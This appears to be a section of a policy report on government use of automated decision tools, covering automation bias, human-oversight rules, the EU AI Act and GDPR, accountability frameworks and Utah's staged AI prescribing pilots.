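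A better test would compare the agency at the centre of a scandal with other agencies in the same country. Suppose trust in a tax authority falls by 12 percentage points after a scandal, while trust in the other agencies falls by 8. The 4-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the damage only if the scandal didn't reduce trust in the other agencies. If distrust spreads between agencies, as the experiments suggest, some of the 8-point fall is also due to the scandal, and 4 points is too low. Researchers could improve the estimate by also surveying the same people before and after the scandal, and comparing those the agency wronged with similar people it did not wrong.

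Complaint numbers are also hard to interpret. They may rise after a scandal because people have lost trust, or because people have learned from the news that they can challenge a debt they had assumed was correct. They may also stay low because the agency is hard to reach, as it was for people who got Robodebt letters.

### What public acceptance leaves out

The people who rated John Smith's judge had nothing at stake. Someone who loses her own benefits may care much more about getting a hearing, or only about the money. The raters were also told who had made the decision and how, while a real claimant may get a letter without knowing that software was involved. And a single rating after a short story is weak evidence of how people would feel after years of dealing with an automated agency.

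Even if real claimants react the same way, their acceptance doesn't show that a decision was justified. This problem predates automation. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion only after the experimenter had fixed the target, too late to change it. They still considered the procedure fairer than did students who had no say.

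A critic in The Nation (2026) argues that AI justice only tries to make people feel that it is fair, and that robot judges "cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard". The second claim is doubtful, since a hearing before an algorithm improved people's ratings about as much as a hearing before a human. But that result strengthens the first claim, because a court could satisfy people with a hearing that had no effect on its decisions. An agency could likewise gain trust by having an official glance at each recommendation, even if the official caught no errors.

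Public distrust is a poor guide to whether a tool decides well. People might rate an algorithm as unfair because they think it is inaccurate, even if it makes half as many mistakes as the officials it replaced. Their distrust would still be a problem for the agency if it led eligible people to stop applying.

An agency could learn more from its own claimants than from imagined cases. It could randomly choose which claimants get an explanation specific to their case or a conversation with an official, then record who appeals, who complies and who applies again. It would also need independent experts to check a sample of the decisions, because a drop in appeals might mean that the explanations or conversations had led people to accept mistakes.

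## Which safeguards preserve expertise and accountability?

Many governments let agencies use automated tools as long as a human approves each decision. This rule seems to combine the tool's accuracy with a person's common sense. It also reassures the public, even when the reviewer barely looks at the case.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve".

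Green argues that most people can't do what these rules require, because they tend to follow bad advice and override good advice. The rules do further harm by letting agencies use tools they should have had to justify. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to use it as long as it didn't determine the sentence. But there is no reason to show judges a score unless it can change some sentences, and if it can, the court's doubts about its quality still matter.

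Oversight rules can also shift blame onto junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but Green puts more of the blame on the people who chose the software.

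The best counterargument is that much of this evidence concerns predictions, and people do better when they have facts to check. For example, the Los Angeles law students could read the highlighted line in the file, and Allegheny's hotline workers knew what the caller had said.

Green would keep human oversight where an agency had tested it and shown that it worked. Most of the rules he studied let an agency assume that its reviewers are effective.

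### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to make reviewers more effective. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that courts, schools and benefits agencies use. *Article 14* requires the supplier to provide the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, reject the output and stop the system.

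Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since even a course on evaluating AI output critically didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a supplier puts a warning on the screen, only the agency can give a reviewer more than four minutes for each file. The Act requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

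Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law published in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in education and law enforcement, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was for systems already in use, so an authority buying a new one may not get the extra time.

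The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. A German lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to question, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would deny having decided anything.

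The ruling partly closes the loophole, because an organisation can no longer escape the GDPR just by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score. But it may be hard to tell how strongly officials rely on a score, since they might have made the same decision without it. An agency could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did.

The GDPR still permits a solely automated decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People can often then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but Green points out that many won't know about this right or have the means to use it.

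### Changing how people work with the tool

One remedy for automation bias is to require officials to commit to a decision before they see the software's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar measures, such as making people wait for the advice. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

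Committing to a decision before seeing the tool's advice didn't fully protect the dermatologists from bad advice. It also takes up much of the time an agency hoped to save, because somebody has to work through every file. But the official keeps practising, and the agency gets a record of what she would have decided alone. If the agency later learns the right answers, it can check whether her decisions improved when she changed her mind.

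An agency can also show officials a prediction without a recommendation. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who read about men in a mental health crisis and chose between medical help and the police. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, they chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed unbiased.

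A prediction without a recommendation can still distort a decision. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to give risk more weight relative to other factors. Leaving out the recommendation also has a drawback when the recommendation is good, because officials may not act on the prediction alone, as in Kentucky.

Neither measure helps an official whose tool has taken over whole cases. Airlines have a similar problem because autopilots do most of the flying, and since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This suggests that a caseworker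 should practise deciding a whole claim, including working out what is missing from the file. But the study didn't compare practice schedules, so it can't show how much practice is enough. The colonoscopy studies don't show this either, because the Polish and Japanese doctors all kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell.

When caseworkers practise on live cases without a decision tool, they lose its benefit in those cases. Suppose the tool gets 4% of claims wrong and caseworkers without it get 9% wrong. An agency that sets aside 500 claims a year for practice should expect about 25 extra mistakes. Staff could practise on closed cases instead, which would harm nobody and let supervisors mark the answers. However, staff would clear no claims during those hours.

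An agency can test whether reviewers are checking a tool's output by planting errors in it. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Some evidence also supports using planted errors in training. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees see a decision aid fail, and those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

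If an agency planted 50 incorrect decisions among a reviewer's cases and she caught 30, it could estimate her detection rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. She would have spent time on fake decisions, and the agency would need a reliable way to stop them from reaching claimants. The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd income may miss one that is wrong but plausible. The agency would have to check separately how often she changes correct decisions.

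An agency can set aside some cases for trainees to decide without the tool, with a supervisor checking their work. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, programmers learned more without AI, but in another, novice doctors did better after training with it. Neither study tested setting cases aside over a whole apprenticeship.

The share of claims an agency must set aside for trainees to decide without the tool depends on how many claims it handles. Five trainees who each need 250 claims a year need 1,250 in total. An agency that handles 1,250 claims a year would have to switch the tool off, while one that handles 25,000 would have to set aside only 5%. Because employers can hire trainees away from each other, a profession might need to require a certain number of unaided cases for qualification.

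### Who answers for the tool?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, consider how an agency can use AI without losing track of who is responsible. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears into it because people treat software as though it could bear blame. Software can't, in their view, because its owners can alter or delete whatever makes it respond to punishment. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions, so an agency can avoid them by meeting three conditions:

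1. Clear and just lines of accountability lead to humans for every decision that AI affects.
2. Staff can verify that the system is working correctly.
3. The agency uses AI only where it doesn't interfere with carrying out the legislature's wishes or with keeping the state stable and capable over the long term.

Accountability is unjust if it falls on someone who had no control. Schmitz and Bryson borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. They argue that an accountable official needs discretion as well as something to lose. A reviewer who gets 30 seconds for each file therefore can't fairly be held accountable for the errors she misses, but the manager who set that pace can.

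Verifying a system doesn't require understanding its inner workings. If an AI lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list against the documents. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible as long as people can read the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the decisions that come out. This seems too optimistic, because a judge who reads "high risk of missing court" may have no way to tell whether it is true of the man in front of her. Statisticians can test the score on past cases, though the selective labels problem limits what they can learn. An agency that uses such a score needs people who can run those tests, and it has to give officials the results.

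The third condition is that agencies keep enough staff to cope with crises and turnover without losing institutional knowledge. This partly protects the skill officials need for these checks. Schmitz and Bryson also value differences in officials' moral outlooks, which make it more likely that somebody will question an instruction or blow the whistle.

The framework is a philosophical argument, presented without a practical trial. Robodebt suggests that it needs an addition, because Colleen Taylor's superiors didn't act on what she found. Besides assigning blame to staff for errors, lines of accountability have to ensure that superiors hear staff's warnings and act on them.

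### Utah's staged approval

Utah is testing oversight that loosens as evidence builds. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

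The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently, with two doctors independently approving each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. Reviews are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, when they cover at least 10% of prescriptions. After a serious failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything.

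Barring an AI from moving to less review until it meets a target for agreement with doctors is much better than a general instruction to keep a human involved. But agreement is an imperfect target, because a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may agree out of automation bias. Careless review could then help the AI qualify for less review. The state could prevent this by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

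Doctors also disagree with each other, so a fixed target for agreement with an AI means little without knowing how often doctors agree. In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Early data in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* indicate that reviewers agreed with this AI as often as they agreed with one another. A third pilot, run by Legion Health, requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's AI has a lower target for the riskier task of starting a treatment. This may make sense because acne often has several reasonable treatments, so two good doctors could easily choose differently.

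The numbers in each stage are small. If the AI made no serious mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true rate of serious error could still be as high as 3%. If it later writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. At that point, safety would depend heavily on patients reporting side effects.

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the company must insure itself against the AI's mistakes. In the last stage, that doctor will be responsible for prescriptions she hasn't seen. By Schmitz and Bryson's standard, holding her responsible is fair only if she can change the AI's rules or stop it.

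In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked state officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they worried that the AI would authorise prescription renewals without enough medical oversight. Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That was a reasonable answer about the first stage, but the state planned to end this approval later. The board can only advise, but it now has a working group that discusses new pilots with the state. Officials also now require Doctronic to prove its AI on 250 renewals for each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total.

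Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's AI might count as a medical device that needs federal approval.

The stages test the AI against its reviewers. They don't show whether the AI's patients do better than similar patients who saw a doctor, or who went untreated because they couldn't see one. They also don't measure the effect on doctors' skills. Nolla hopes to free dermatologists for harder cases, but if such apps treated most mild acne, trainees might see too little of it to learn from. One small pilot is unlikely to have that effect.

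### When to do without the tool

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, publish the justification and get approval through a democratic process before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to do this for surveillance technology, and the city council makes the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because he would object to the surveillance even if the technology were more accurate.

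For other uses, he considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the tool is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable. Software can do most of the work if the tool is reliable and the decision follows fixed rules, and too much human involvement may then make things worse. In cases between these, people should decide without the tool unless a trial shows that it helps them.

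An agency could run such a trial before it buys. It would give its own staff several hundred past cases with known answers, and let them use the tool for a random half. These are three results it might get:

| Errors by staff alone | Errors by the tool alone | Errors by staff with the tool | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 7% | Staff without the tool |
| 9% | 8% | 5% | Staff with the tool |
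| 9% | 4% | 6% | The tool, with staff hearing objections |

In the last row, a rule requiring staff to approve every decision would raise the error rate from 4% to 6%. The agency would still need to consider how serious the remaining errors were. It should also repeat the test without the tool a year later to see whether its staff have got worse.

An agency that can't find enough cases with known answers has good reason not to let a tool decide, because it wouldn't notice if the tool went wrong. Agencies should also refuse a tool whose savings depend on dismissing the only people who could check it or take over from it. In sentencing, even a favourable error rate for predictions wouldn't justify letting a tool decide, because a sentence also depends on what the offender deserves.

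Making the tool's supporters prove their case delays any benefit the tool would bring. If it would halve an agency's mistakes, each year of delay leaves people with wrong decisions that the tool would have got right. An agency with a poor record therefore has more reason to run the trial soon.

Institutions can improve outcomes without a decision tool. In a randomised trial in New York City, published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth. A court that wants more defendants to turn up could send reminders before buying a risk score, and its judges would stay in practice at setting bail.
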